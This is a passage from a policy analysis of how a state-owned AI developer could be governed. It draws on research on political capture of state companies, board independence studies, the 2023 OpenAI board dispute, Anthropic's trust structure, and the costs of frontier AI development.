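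Other factors could also have limited political capture. Slovenia was the richest of the six countries and joined the European Union in 2004, and Croatia joined in 2013. EU rules restrict the subsidies governments can give companies, which makes political favours harder to pay for, regardless of who owns the shares. Governments willing to create an independent owner may also already interfere less. Croatia's ownership body had limited independence. A ministry started the appointment process, the body advertised the post and proposed a candidate, and the cabinet made the decision.

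The group included only Slovenia and Croatia, so Kuzman could not separate the effect of the ownership body from everything else the two countries had in common. The result is a reason to try such a body, but a government shouldn't rely on one to protect an AI developer.

### Who chooses the managers

Leutert and Vortherms (2021), in *Personnel Power*, followed 243 leaders of about 50 of China's largest state companies from 2003 to 2017. A government commission called SASAC owns the holding company at the top of each corporate group and grades its leaders from A to E every year. But the Communist Party's Central Organization Department appoints and removes the chairman, general manager and Party secretary.

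Leutert and Vortherms counted leaders as having a patron if the official in charge when they were appointed was still in office. The patron could be China's top leader, the director of SASAC or the director of the Organization Department. Each year, leaders with a patron had about a 92% chance of remaining in a senior position in a state company or in government, compared with 88% for those without one. Those who did not remain retired, died or lost their posts over corruption.

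A tie to the director of the Organization Department raised a leader's chances by 5 percentage points. A tie to the director of SASAC, the legal owner, had no statistically significant effect, but the two estimates were too close to show that one tie mattered more.

The Party also used its power as a demanding shareholder would. Leaders were 3.6 percentage points less likely to remain if their company's return on assets had fallen. The measure of patronage is also rough, because recently appointed leaders are the most likely to have a patron still in office. Leutert and Vortherms allowed for years in the job, which should reduce this problem. They studied careers rather than business decisions, so they can't tell whether leaders with patrons did more political favours. Still, the Chinese arrangement is a clear warning for the holding-company model that a government can move a company's shares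 to a separate body and keep control of its managers through appointments.

A similar power exists in democracies. Austrian ministries appoint the top managers of state companies, and coalition parties sometimes put a junior minister in a partner's ministry to keep watch. According to Leutert and Vortherms, Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik found in *The Politics of Patronage and Coalition* (2014) that ministers were more likely to choose managers from their own party when they had no junior minister from a coalition partner watching them. The restraint came from a political rival inside the ministry, whatever the company's legal form. A government could apply the same idea to an AI developer by giving an opposition party a seat on the panel that nominates directors.

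### Influence with few shares or none

China's AI companies show that a state may not need to be a company's main owner to influence it. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) examined 15 companies that the government has named AI "National Champions", including Baidu, Tencent and Huawei. State bodies owned 6.17% of each company on average, and ten had no state shareholding.

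Cheng and Lim describe several other sources of influence, including a seat on the board. A subsidiary of the state-owned phone company China Mobile bought a minority stake in iFlytek, which makes speech recognition software. As part of the deal, iFlytek set up a strategy committee to advise on research priorities and major investments, and the subsidiary nominates at least one committee member. At the insurer Ping An, the chairman of a state company with a 5.29% stake sits on a similar committee. Ping An reported that it had adopted all the committee members' suggestions.

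The state also holds golden shares, often about 1% of a company, which can let it veto investments and the choice of executives. A fund controlled by China's internet regulator has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba. The regulator therefore writes rules for companies in which it is a shareholder.

Personal ties matter even where the state has no shares. The founders of Tencent, Baidu and JD.com have all held seats in national political bodies. Cheng and Lim also cite Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng, who found that only five of the founders or controllers of China's 100 largest private companies had no formal ties to the party-state.

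Cheng and Lim consider the relationship collaborative and not necessarily autocratic. Founders still run most of these companies from day to day, and the companies help shape the rules they work under. The paper doesn't measure results, so it describes how officials could influence decisions but doesn't show that they changed any particular one.

Cheng and Lim argue that companies often follow state priorities because their managers know what officials expect. This points to a gap in the arm's-length model, because a law that makes ministers publish their directions can't expose influence that involves no direction. The managers of a wholly state-owned developer would have at least as much reason to guess what the government wanted, since the government could also choose their successors.

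### The OECD's advice to owners

The OECD's *Safeguarding State‑Owned Enterprises from Undue Influence* concentrates on two decisions that it considers especially open to interference, the setting of a company's objectives and the choice of its directors. It also repeats the OECD's advice to keep owner and regulator apart, preferably by putting ownership in one central body. Its other main recommendations are these:

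- Give each company clear objectives, and change them only openly and when its mission has fundamentally changed.
- Choose directors on merit through a process that the public can follow.
- Let the owner's staff report suspected wrongdoing to someone outside their own ministry.

Clear objectives make an improper request easier to recognise. A request to launch an unsafe model plainly conflicts with a mandate that puts safety first, but almost any request would fit a mandate for "national leadership in AI".

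The OECD acknowledges that where the rule of law is weak, a central owner concentrates power and can itself become a target for capture, as 1MDB did in Malaysia. Corruption cases also suggest that politicians often bypass the ownership entity. Yet no government told the OECD that this had happened in its own country, and few seem to have thought much about what the owner could do if it did.

According to Norway's reply to the OECD, ministers vote the state's shares at general meetings and can use those meetings to instruct the board, even on a single decision. Directors who disagree must normally comply or resign. The government says it is cautious about using this power, partly because the minister could become responsible for the decision.

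But a Norwegian board does not have to follow an instruction that conflicts with the law or the company's articles. If an AI developer's articles prohibited releasing any model that had failed its safety test, the board could lawfully refuse to release one. A minister who controlled all the shares could change the articles first, but only by a formal vote that left a record.

### What capture of an AI developer would look like

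Political capture of an AI developer could affect when it launches models, which users it favours, the political content of its models' answers and whom the government uses the models to monitor. Research on other state companies is more useful for understanding some of these effects than others.

The evidence on state companies applies most directly to launch dates. Alok and Ayyagari (2015), cited by Kuzman, found that state companies were more likely to announce investment projects in election years. Launching an AI model offers a minister much the same publicity as announcing a new factory, and a launch is easier to reschedule. Kuzman's results on hiring and debt also suggest that managers change their plans to suit an election. None of this work involves a failed safety test, though, and some managers who would hire a few hundred extra people for a minister might still refuse to release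 a dangerous product.

A captured developer could also favour particular users, for example by giving a party donor cheap computing time or a friendly newspaper early access to a new model. State banks are a reasonable comparison because they also ration something valuable. Asim Khwaja and Atif Mian (2005) found that politically connected firms in Pakistan borrowed more from government banks than other firms did and defaulted more often. Kuzman's study is less useful here because she counted the extra jobs but didn't record who got them.

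Company accounts are unlikely to reveal slanted outputs, because training a chatbot to be slightly more favourable to the government than to the opposition needs no surplus staff and little extra money. State broadcasters would be a better comparison than railways or power companies. The Chinese case is suggestive because the Communist Party first proposed its version of golden shares in 2013 for state-owned media companies, and the state later extended it to technology companies. But Cheng and Lim did not test whether the shares changed any AI model's outputs.

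Surveillance tools are harder to judge. The two largest state stakes in Cheng and Lim's list are in Hikvision, which makes video surveillance equipment, and Yitu, which works on facial recognition. But SenseTime and Megvii make similar technology and had no state shareholding, so the list doesn't clearly show that the state buys into companies whose products help it watch people. Ownership figures also don't show whether police use the technology to look for a missing child or to follow an opposition candidate, and only the second would be capture.

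### Evidence that would settle the question

To settle the argument, researchers would need to track what the developer does, because both sides expect a strict law to reduce the number of orders ministers publish. If distance works, an arm's-length law should lead to fewer launches timed for elections and fewer directors losing their seats after a change of government. If the law only hides interference, published orders will become rarer, but launches and dismissals will still follow the political calendar.

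The most convincing comparison would follow the same companies before and after a change in who appoints their directors, alongside similar companies unaffected by the change. This would avoid the main weakness of Kuzman's comparison between countries. Researchers could study reforms such as Italy's changes to the boards of state companies this way, though in industries far removed from AI.

State-owned AI developers are too few for a large statistical study, so each one would have to keep unusually good records. It could log every failed safety test with its date, every proposed release and every contact between managers and ministers, and let an auditor outside the government read the log. To check separately for slanted outputs, outside researchers could put the same few thousand political questions to each version of a model and look for changes around elections. A change might have an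 innocent cause, such as new training data, but the developer would at least have to explain it.

A single well-documented refusal would also be evidence of independence, provided the same directors were still in office after the next round of appointments.

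## Do independent boards change what state companies do?

If a minister puts pressure on a state company, its directors are the ones who have to resist, so governments have spent years trying to appoint more independent directors. The OECD's *Boards of Directors of State-Owned Enterprises*, a 2013 review of practice in more than 30 economies, concluded that efforts to shield boards from political intervention had generally worked. Since then, economists have tested whether changing the directors changes what a company does, mostly in businesses such as water, gas and local transport.

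### What a board can decide

Most state companies' boards have wide formal powers. The OECD found that 27 of 40 jurisdictions leave a state company's strategy entirely to its board, within the objectives the government sets. In eight others, the shareholder must approve the strategy, and in the remaining five the board can't set one by itself.

Boards have less say over who runs the company. Only 60% of jurisdictions expect the board to appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Elsewhere, a ministry or the head of government usually decides. In the release case, a board without this power could vote for a ten-week delay but could not appoint or dismiss the chief executive who had to carry it out.

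Directors also don't normally vote on product launches. They approve a yearly plan and leave the rest to managers. An AI developer's articles of association would need to require board approval for the release of a new model. Otherwise, the chief executive could release one and tell the directors at their next meeting.

### Independent of whom?

An independent director is a board member with no tie to the government, the management or another interested party that could sway their judgement. The OECD's similar 2024 definition excludes civil servants, public officials, elected politicians and anyone the company pays for something other than being a director. It also requires competence and an independent mindset.

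The benchmark the OECD used to compare countries is older and weaker. It excludes the company's recent managers, employees and auditors, its business partners, its large shareholders and their relatives, and it requires limits on how long directors serve. It doesn't mention ties to the state, so a serving civil servant could count as independent. Even so, only two of 41 jurisdictions, Finland and Greece, apply a matching definition to all their state companies. Of 48 jurisdictions, only 15 require a minimum number of independent directors, and 12 don't ban elected politicians from boards.

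Independence from ministers protects against political interference, and independence from managers protects against self-serving insiders. The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance* (2024) warns of both dangers. A director may be able to resist one but not the other.

| Possible director | Tie to ministers | Tie to managers | Likely weakness when a model fails its test |
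|---|---|---|---|
| Official from the technology ministry | Strong | Weak | Knows the minister wants a launch |
| Former head of research at the developer | Weak | Strong | Trusts old colleagues who call the fault minor |
| Professor whose laboratory gets free computing time from the developer | Weak | Moderate | Could lose the computing time by annoying the managers |
| Retired judge | None | None | May not understand the test |

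### Two Italian laws

The best evidence comes from *Board composition and performance of state-owned enterprises* (Baltrunaite, Cannella and colleagues, 2021), which studied two Italian laws that changed who sat on the boards of state companies. The first, passed in August 2011, required women to hold 20% of the seats after a board's next renewal and 33% after the two renewals that followed. The second, passed in 2012, barred some former local politicians from executive posts. Its sponsors wanted to stop parties from giving jobs at state companies as consolation to politicians who had lost office.

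Both laws applied to companies majority-owned by public bodies. Companies with a public minority shareholder were exempt, so the economists used them as a comparison group. They followed about 7,500 companies, roughly half of each kind, from 2008 to 2018.

Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed:

effect = (state companies after − before) − (minority-owned companies after − before)

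Women's share of board seats in state companies rose from 10% in 2011 to 22% in 2018. But women were joining other boards too. Baltrunaite and colleagues estimate that the reforms had added about 7 percentage points by 2018, which implies that roughly 5 points of the 12-point rise would have happened without them.

The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the laws. Nobody can observe that directly, but the two groups did move together between 2008 and 2011. The economists also compared each company with its own past and accounted for good and bad years in each region and industry. Their average estimates for the years after 2011 are as follows.

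| Outcome | Change in state companies relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Women's share of board seats | Up 4 percentage points |
| Former politicians' share | Down 2 points |
| Share of directors over 65 | Down nearly 2 points |
| Measured talent of directors | Up about 4.5% |
| Gross profit as a share of assets | Up about 1 point |
| Debt | Down about 1 point, on weaker evidence |
| Revenue per worker | No detectable change |

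"Talent" here means only a director's estimated contribution to a company's productivity. The economists estimated this by tracking directors who sat on several boards or moved between them, and ranked the results on a scale of 1 to 1,000. The average for state companies rose by about 24 places, from about 508. More talented men joining the boards accounted for about 40% of the improvement, more talented women joining for a similar amount, and weaker men leaving for about a fifth.

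Oddly, revenue per worker didn't change after directors with better productivity records arrived. The talent score uses a broader measure of productivity, which may explain part of the mismatch. Profits can also rise for reasons that have little to do with efficiency, such as a water company with no competitors raising its prices.

The profits don't seem to have come from worse service, though. Baltrunaite and colleagues compared regions and services where state companies employed a large share of the workforce with those where they employed a small share. Moving from the lower quarter of that range to the upper quarter was associated with a modest but noticeable improvement in residents' satisfaction, about a fifth of a standard deviation. More objective measures, such as water leakage and recycling, improved by a similar amount overall, but the estimates for single years were too imprecise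 to rule out no change.

### What the Italian result leaves open

Baltrunaite and colleagues reported the same pattern in the 2025 journal version. This pattern is good evidence that changing a state company's directors can change its results. It doesn't isolate the effect of removing politicians, because the two laws took effect almost together.

If anything, the quota is the more likely cause, because it changed twice as many seats as the ban. The ban applied only to people seeking an executive post who had held office in a nearby local government in the previous two years. A mayor who had stepped down three years earlier could still run the bus company. Politicians had held 32% of the seats in state companies in 2011, so a fall of 2 percentage points left most of them in place.

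A third change makes the result even harder to interpret. The quota exempted companies run by a sole director instead of a board, and their share rose from 23% to 38% of state companies, compared with a rise from 18% to 22% in the comparison group. Baltrunaite and colleagues suspect that some public owners were avoiding the quota. A 2016 decree also made a sole director the normal arrangement in state-controlled companies. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having no board at all, which would weaken the case for stronger boards.

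The study also didn't measure independence. A new director who has never held office may still be the mayor's business partner.

### Boards full of politicians

An earlier Italian study, *Board Composition, Political Connections and Performance in State-Owned Enterprises* (Menozzi, Gutiérrez Urtiaga and Vannoni, 2011), looked at politicians more directly. It examined the backgrounds of 1,630 directors at 114 local gas, water and electricity companies between 1994 and 2004. It counted directors as politically connected if they had ever held a seat in parliament or local government, belonged to a party, or had well-known links to one. The average board had about six members, and between five and six of them were connected.

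Each additional connected director was associated with about 2% more employees in the same year. Staff numbers carry over from year to year, so the estimates imply a workforce about 10% larger in the long run if the director stays. Return on investment, which averaged 6.9%, was about 0.4 percentage points lower for each additional connected director.

These estimates are less reliable than the later Italian ones. The boards had so few unconnected directors that those with more politicians were usually just larger. When Menozzi and colleagues separated board size from the politicians' share of seats, only size predicted employment and only the politicians' share predicted profits, though the evidence on profits was just moderately strong. No law had changed the boards from outside, so the economists used each company's earlier figures to separate cause from effect. That method is hard to check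 when it uses so many past values for so few companies.

Menozzi and colleagues found that directors whom the companies called independent had no detectable effect on jobs or profits. They suspect that these directors shared the politicians' aims, and they recognised some of them as people with ties to the controlling shareholder. A government could likewise fill an AI developer's board with nominally independent directors without changing how the company behaves.

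A third result comes from *Political Connectedness, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* (2016), in which Polona Domadenik, Janez Prašnikar and Jan Svejnar studied nearly all Slovenian joint-stock companies with at least 100 employees from 2000 to 2010. Companies with a larger share of politically connected people on their supervisory boards were less productive. Many of the companies were not majority state-owned, so the result is more informative about political connections in general than about state ownership. Kuzman's failure to find clear harm from replacing Slovenian directors doesn't contradict this result, because her sample begins in 2010, the year this one ends, and she measured director turnover rather than political connections.

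### What politicians can bring

Politicians on a board can benefit a company. Mara Faccio, whose work Menozzi and colleagues review, studied about 20,000 companies in 47 countries and found that a company's value rose when one of its top officers or large shareholders entered politics. Studies of American and German companies also found benefits from political connections. A director who knows the energy minister could get an AI developer's data centre connected to the grid a year earlier, which might help the developer more than anything an independent accountant on the board could do.

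Most of that research covers private companies, and what benefits one company can harm everyone else. Federico Cingano and Paolo Pinotti found that politically connected private firms in Italy earned more revenue but were no more productive. The extra sales seemed to come from public bodies shifting their purchases towards connected firms. Revenue gained through connections is even less impressive when the state owns the company, because a favour from the finance ministry just moves money from one public account to another.

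The better argument for political representation on the board concerns the company's purpose. Baltrunaite and colleagues accept that some may make sense where a company has important public objectives. An elected politician can reasonably insist that an AI developer serve speakers of a minority language, or ask who will lose their job when a model is released. Independent directors from banks and technology companies may never raise either issue.

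A government could get most of this without giving politicians a vote on releases. It could put the public aims in the mandate and let a legislator from each main party attend board meetings as an observer. The observers could speak for the public and would hear about a failed test in time to object.

### Better profits and safer decisions

None of the three studies measured safety, and profit is a poor substitute for it. In the release case, a delay reduces this year's revenue, but the harm it prevents never appears in the accounts, so a board that raised profits by a point might also be one that launched early.

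The measure of talent has the same problem. A director who often delayed projects until engineers finished testing could easily lower a company's measured productivity and so rank near the bottom.

Two of the Italian findings are more relevant. State companies borrowed less and became less likely to default, so their new boards may have been more cautious, at least with money. The finding on water leakage is even more relevant, because a board has to spend money now on pipes that nobody sees. But meters can detect leaks, and engineers have over a century of experience repairing them. Directors of an AI developer would have little past experience to help them judge a fault that might cause no trouble or a great deal.

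These studies give a government reason to choose directors more carefully, but very little evidence that those directors would stop a dangerous release. The experience of private AI companies is more relevant, but there are only a few cases.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, and its legal duty was to the organisation's mission, not to investors. Three of its six members were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, the policy researcher Helen Toner and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. On 17 November they and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board."

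The directors had the legal power to fire Altman, and no minister or investor could overrule them. But Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion, and they would have lost a lot of money if it had collapsed. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

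The dispute was about trust in the chief executive. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. The dismissal is still the clearest case of an AI company's board trying to use its strongest power.

Poor communication was one of the board's weaknesses. Toner later said that the directors learned from Twitter about ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A board that doesn't know a launch is coming can't evaluate a safety test for it. The directors also told the staff almost nothing about their reasons, so employees had little reason to put the board's decision ahead of their loyalty to Altman and the value of their shares.

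Sutskever's case illustrates how a director with technical expertise may lack independence. He understood the technology far better than the outside directors, but he was also an employee whose colleagues wanted Altman back. Within three days he had signed the staff letter and publicly regretted his vote.

OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025 after negotiating with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. Its safety committee, which the machine learning professor Zico Kolter chaired at the time, can require the company to halt a release. This power is easier to use than the power to dismiss the chief executive, because holding back one model does not put the whole company at risk. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, still sat on both boards, as did most of the other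 directors.

### Anthropic's trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, adding a layer above the board. Anthropic (2026) says the trustees are independent of its management and investors. The company announced that Ben Bernanke, who led the US central bank through the 2008 financial crisis, had joined them in July. Kahn (2026) reports that the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs followed in October.

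*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board in early October, when it had seven seats. Ordinary shareholders had elected two directors, founders Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares had elected one. The trust was entitled to elect the other four but had filled only three of those seats. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, decides tied votes.

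The trust had a majority only when all four of its seats were filled, because the other directors held three. With one trust seat empty, a vote that divided along the same lines would tie at three each, and the chief executive would win. A state developer with a similar board could lose its independent majority if one director resigned and nobody promptly replaced them. Its articles could prevent this by letting the remaining independent directors cast the missing vote until the seat was filled.

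Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, which keeps managers and ministers out of the process but leaves nobody outside able to correct a bad choice. The trust agreement is secret. As loops notes, the company's charter gives shareholders no way to override the trust without its consent, so any such power must be in that agreement. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' approval. Outsiders don't know how large that supermajority must be, or whether the trustees can demand to see a failed safety test.

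Critics still questioned Anthropic's trust structure, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*. Kahn thinks selling shares to the public will put more pressure on it. Anthropic began presenting its planned share sale to investors on 10 November, according to its *Announcements*, and loops expected it to amend its charter again just before the sale to give the founders special voting rights. The trust has never publicly opposed management over a release, so nobody knows what would happen if it did.

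### When the engineers threaten to leave

A state developer's staff could rebel too. Suppose that, in the release case, the board votes to wait ten weeks, and the chief executive and thirty leading engineers say they will join a private rival unless the launch goes ahead at the summit. Private companies would pay them more, and the board needs the engineers to fix the fault. Fixed terms would keep the directors in their seats, but the company might no longer be able to finish the work.

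No statute can make engineers stay, but a government could make a revolt less likely. It could avoid tying bonuses to a launch date and let the board publish its reasons for delaying a release, with the dangerous technical details removed. Employees who can read those reasons are less likely to believe a rumour that the directors have panicked. The board could also keep a deputy ready to run the company.

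The directors would also need to know that they were right about the fault. At least two of them should have trained or tested large models and have no continuing financial interest in the developer or its rivals. Few people qualify, so the board may have to recruit some directors abroad. The board should also have a few testers of its own, with a separate budget and full access to the model, so that independent directors do not have to rely on management's account when judging the managers.

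### Pulling the two reforms apart

Researchers could use Italian data to answer part of the question about politicians. State companies that already had a sole director in 2011 were exempt from the women's quota, but the ban on former politicians should have covered them because a sole director is an executive. Baltrunaite and colleagues' sample contains roughly 750 such companies, which researchers could compare with minority-owned companies that also had sole directors. If profits and services improved at the sole-director state companies as well, removing politicians probably helped. If they didn't, the quota would look like the main cause.

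To study safety, researchers would need different measures. In railways, water and power, they could check whether new directors led to fewer injuries, fewer failed inspections and quicker repairs after a warning. The number of times a board delayed a project against the managers' advice would be especially useful.

Researchers could test how directors make decisions about AI more directly with an experiment. They could recruit several hundred experienced board members, including officials, independent business people and AI specialists, and ask them to vote on whether to launch a system that had failed a safety test. Half of each group would read the engineers' original report, and the other half would read a summary by a manager who wanted to launch. If the specialists voted to delay the launch after reading either version, but the others did so only after reading the original, a government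 would know that its board needed both specialists and unedited reports. The experiment would not show how the same people would vote under pressure from a minister.

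## Which model performs well enough to build advanced AI?

Good directors are of little use if few customers want the company's models. Suppose a state-owned developer passes every safety test, but its models are two years behind those of private companies. Hospitals and ministries will buy from the private companies, and the state's safety rules will govern a product that hardly anyone uses. The best testers may leave for laboratories with more capable models. An embarrassed minister may then demand that the developer catch up within a year, and the developer may cut testing because it is the easiest part of the schedule to shorten.

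Being behind also has advantages. A follower can learn from other developers' accidents before it trains a model capable of causing the same ones, and its weaker models can usually do less harm. Rival governments also have less reason to race against a follower. A developer six months behind the leaders could be in a fairly good position, provided its owner is willing to stay behind.

How well a state-owned developer must perform depends on what the state wants from it. An AI model that answers questions in a minority language about state benefits can be far less capable than one meant to find weaknesses in the power grid before an enemy does.

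The closest evidence on how the three governance models perform comes from public agencies, manufacturers and state companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Most of it measures value for money or profit, not technical ability.

### Agencies at arm's length

From the 1980s, many governments moved work out of ministries to semi-autonomous agencies, a process scholars call agencification. They expected specialised managers with clear targets to do the work better and more cheaply. Overman and van Thiel (2016), in *Agencification and Public Sector Performance*, tested that expectation in 20 countries and found that, overall, agencification had a negative effect on both the output and the efficiency of the public sector.

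*The role of agencification in achieving value-for-money in public spending* (Cingolani and Fazekas, 2019) studies individual purchases instead of whole countries. It matches contracts that 99 agencies in Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom awarded between 2006 and 2016 with contracts that the rest of central government awarded for similar goods, of similar value and in the same year. For each contract, it calculates how far the winning bid fell below the price that officials had estimated beforehand.

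The agencies received an average discount of 9.4%, compared with 6.6% for the rest of central government. Cingolani and Fazekas value this difference of 2.8 percentage points at about €1.7 billion over the period. Agencies that had existed for at least six years gained 5.2 points, while younger ones gained 2.0. The results varied widely by country.

| Country | Change in discount | Change in time taken to choose a supplier |
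|---|---|---|
| Spain | Up 7.3 points | 29 days shorter |
| United Kingdom | Up 0.3 points, not statistically significant | 48 days longer |
| Germany | Down 0.8 points, not statistically significant | No detectable change |

The average gain therefore comes almost entirely from Spain. Spain closed many of its new agencies or merged them back into ministries, and the study covers only agencies that were operating. Some of the apparent benefit of age may exist because weaker agencies did not last six years.

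The two studies can both be right. An agency may buy medicines more cheaply while the government as a whole spends more on supervising its agencies and finds it harder to coordinate them. Cingolani and Fazekas acknowledge that they left out those costs and the cost of setting up the agencies. A measure of the whole public sector should include them.

The 20-country comparison has its own problems. It measured value for money by dividing a score for government performance by the share of national income that the government spends. A country with many pensioners would do badly on that measure however it organised its agencies. Governments may also create more agencies to improve poor services, in which case the agencies did not cause the poor performance.

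Kim and Cho's study of 44 South Korean agencies, which Cingolani and Fazekas review, suggests that agencies kept at a distance from government still need supervision. Agencies with more freedom over staff and money performed worse, and those whose results the government assessed performed better.

An AI developer spends most of its money on purchases, so the findings on discounts are relevant, but their relevance is limited because discounts depend on suppliers competing for the order. For the most advanced AI chips, customers compete to buy from Nvidia. A delay of 48 days, like the one at the British agencies, could cost a developer more than a discount of a few percentage points would save. Six years is also a long time to wait for an agency to mature, given that ChatGPT did not exist six years before the end of 2026.

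### State ownership in manufacturing

The OECD's trade staff have compared state and private ownership more directly. *Quantifying the Role of State Enterprises in Industrial Subsidies* (Matsumoto, Papazian and Sauvage, 2024) used data on more than 450 manufacturers in 14 sectors from 2005 to 2022. Profitability tended to fall as the state's share of a company rose. Companies at least half owned by the state earned an average pre-tax return on assets of 4.9%, or 4.4% excluding those from the Gulf, where manufacturers often get cheap energy.

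Companies with large state stakes earned less even though they received more help. When Matsumoto and colleagues subtracted grants and the benefit of cheap loans, the companies' average return on equity became negative. They warn that this calculation is hypothetical, because companies would have behaved differently without the money. State-owned firms appeared to do better than private ones in cement and cars, but cheap energy and compulsory joint ventures with foreign carmakers in China probably explain much of the difference.

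Majority state-owned companies were also less productive than companies in which the state held less than 10%. Companies in which the state held between 25% and 49% produced less per worker than private ones but had higher total factor productivity, which accounts for capital and materials as well as labour.

In preliminary estimates reported in a footnote to the paper, subsidies accounted for most of the link between state ownership and low productivity, and ownership by itself explained little or nothing. If that holds up, a government could own an AI developer without making it inefficient, as long as it didn't subsidise the company more than its rivals. But a state developer trying to catch up with the leading developers would need public money for years before it earned much. Private laboratories also lose billions, but their investors can stop funding them. A soft budget constraint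 makes that less likely at a state company.

None of these figures separates companies under a ministry from those at arm's length or under a holding company, but they do suggest which technologies suit state companies. In 2022, semiconductors were one of only three sectors in which each of the ten largest companies was less than a quarter state-owned. In chips, as in AI, a company that falls behind has to catch up with competitors that are still improving.

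High-speed trains are a more encouraging example. Between 2004 and 2006, foreign manufacturers that wanted Chinese contracts had to form joint ventures with two state-owned train makers and share their technology. The Chinese companies introduced high-speed trains in 2007, and in 2009 one of them won a major contract over its foreign competitors. Their successor, CRRC, made 45% of its sales to the state railway between 2014 and 2022. A state company can evidently catch up quickly if it can get the technology and has a guaranteed customer.

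A state-owned AI developer could use the many research methods that are public, and the government could tell its own departments to buy the developer's models. But an AI model can be out of date within a year, whereas a train design stays useful for decades.

### Singapore's companies and Singapore itself

Singapore is the usual counterexample to the evidence against state ownership. *Government Ownership and the Performance of Government-Linked Companies* (Ang and Ding, 2006) compared companies under Temasek with other Singaporean companies. Temasek's companies had higher market valuations and better corporate governance, even after Ang and Ding controlled for profitability, debt, size and foreign ownership.

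An earlier study, *Do government-linked companies underperform?* (Feng, Sun and Tong, 2004), found slightly weaker performance by state-linked companies. It examined 30 of them and matched most with private companies of similar size in the same industry. The state-linked companies earned less profit per dollar of sales but otherwise did about as well, and their shares gave investors similar returns. All 30 were listed on the stock exchange, though, and a government may prefer to list its better companies.

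Temasek's way of choosing directors may have helped. *The State as Shareholder* (Sim, Thomson and Yeong) reports that independent directors held 64% of the board seats at Temasek's listed companies, compared with 48% at other listed companies. The chair was independent or non-executive at 74% of Temasek's listed companies, compared with 28% of the others. The paper also reports that in 2012, Temasek's 20-year return to its shareholder was two and a half times that of the Singapore stock market, a figure based on Temasek's own annual reviews.

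These studies can't separate Temasek's effect from that of conditions in Singapore, including the low corruption and political restraint that Thabane thinks South Africa would struggle to copy. Feng and colleagues credit Singapore's openness to foreign competition and its well-functioning markets for labour, products and capital. Because of that competition, a badly run airline in Singapore loses passengers to foreign airlines whether or not the state owns it.

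Malaysia offers a rough comparison because it also holds many companies through state investment companies. One of the largest is Khazanah Nasional, which the prime minister chairs. Isa and Lee (2016), in *The Performance of Government-Linked Companies in Malaysia*, found that state-linked companies did worse than similar private ones between 2008 and 2013. Ting and Lean (2015) studied 257 listed Malaysian companies from 1997 to 2009 and found that those with more government ownership performed worse. But in a shorter study, *Are Malaysian government-linked companies (GLCs) creating value?*, Lau and Tong (2008) concluded that government involvement raised the value of companies.

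On balance, Malaysia's state-linked companies seem to have done worse against their private competitors than Singapore's did, despite broadly similar ownership. The comparison is loose because the studies cover different years and use different methods, but it gives a government little reason to expect Singapore's results from copying Temasek's legal form. If the government then required every ministry to use the state-owned developer's models, it would also remove the competition that Feng and colleagues think kept Singapore's companies efficient.

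Even a well-run state company can have trouble abroad. Singapore's telecoms company, SingTel, failed to buy companies in Hong Kong and Malaysia in 2000. *Corporate Governance and Valuation of GLCs in Singapore* (Ang and Ding, 2001) reports that the prime minister accepted that the government's stakes were hindering expansion, because foreigners wrongly believed the companies were not independent. Foreign hospitals and banks would probably be more suspicious of a state-owned AI model than of a state-owned telephone company, since they would have to trust it with their data.

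### The price of staying near the front

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, as Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. That loss excludes $2.6 billion in share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Together these figures imply costs of about $23.5 billion for the quarter. At that rate, OpenAI's annual costs would be nearly as high as the Swiss federal government's annual spending.

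Anthropic, by contrast, had an operating loss of only $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion in the same quarter, which implies costs of about $17.5 billion. The two companies' revenue figures aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. But both companies' costs far exceed most public research budgets.

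A state developer would not need to match all of this. Much of the money pays for running models for customers, and a government could limit its service to public bodies. The final training run is also a smaller part of the total cost than many people assume, because developers spend a great deal more on experiments that never become products. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027.

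Private companies can pay for those experiments by selling shares. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. At that valuation, selling 2% of the company would raise $25 billion. A ministry has no shares to sell. A wholly state-owned company or a holding company could sell some, but the new investors would expect a return.

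Pay is a smaller cost than computing but may cause more political trouble. OpenAI's share-based pay was $2.6 billion in a single quarter. If it had 10,000 employees, that would average $260,000 each, on top of their salaries. The Sanders bill would not let its commission pay any staff member that much in a year. The best-known researchers get far more than the average, and in 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few of them packages worth more than $100 million.

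Paying 500 researchers $2 million each would cost $1 billion a year, about 1% of what OpenAI spends at its current rate. A finance minister could fund these salaries more easily than justify paying civil servants several times as much as the head of government. An arm's-length or holding company can set its own pay, but it can't offer shares that might multiply in value unless the state is willing to part with some.

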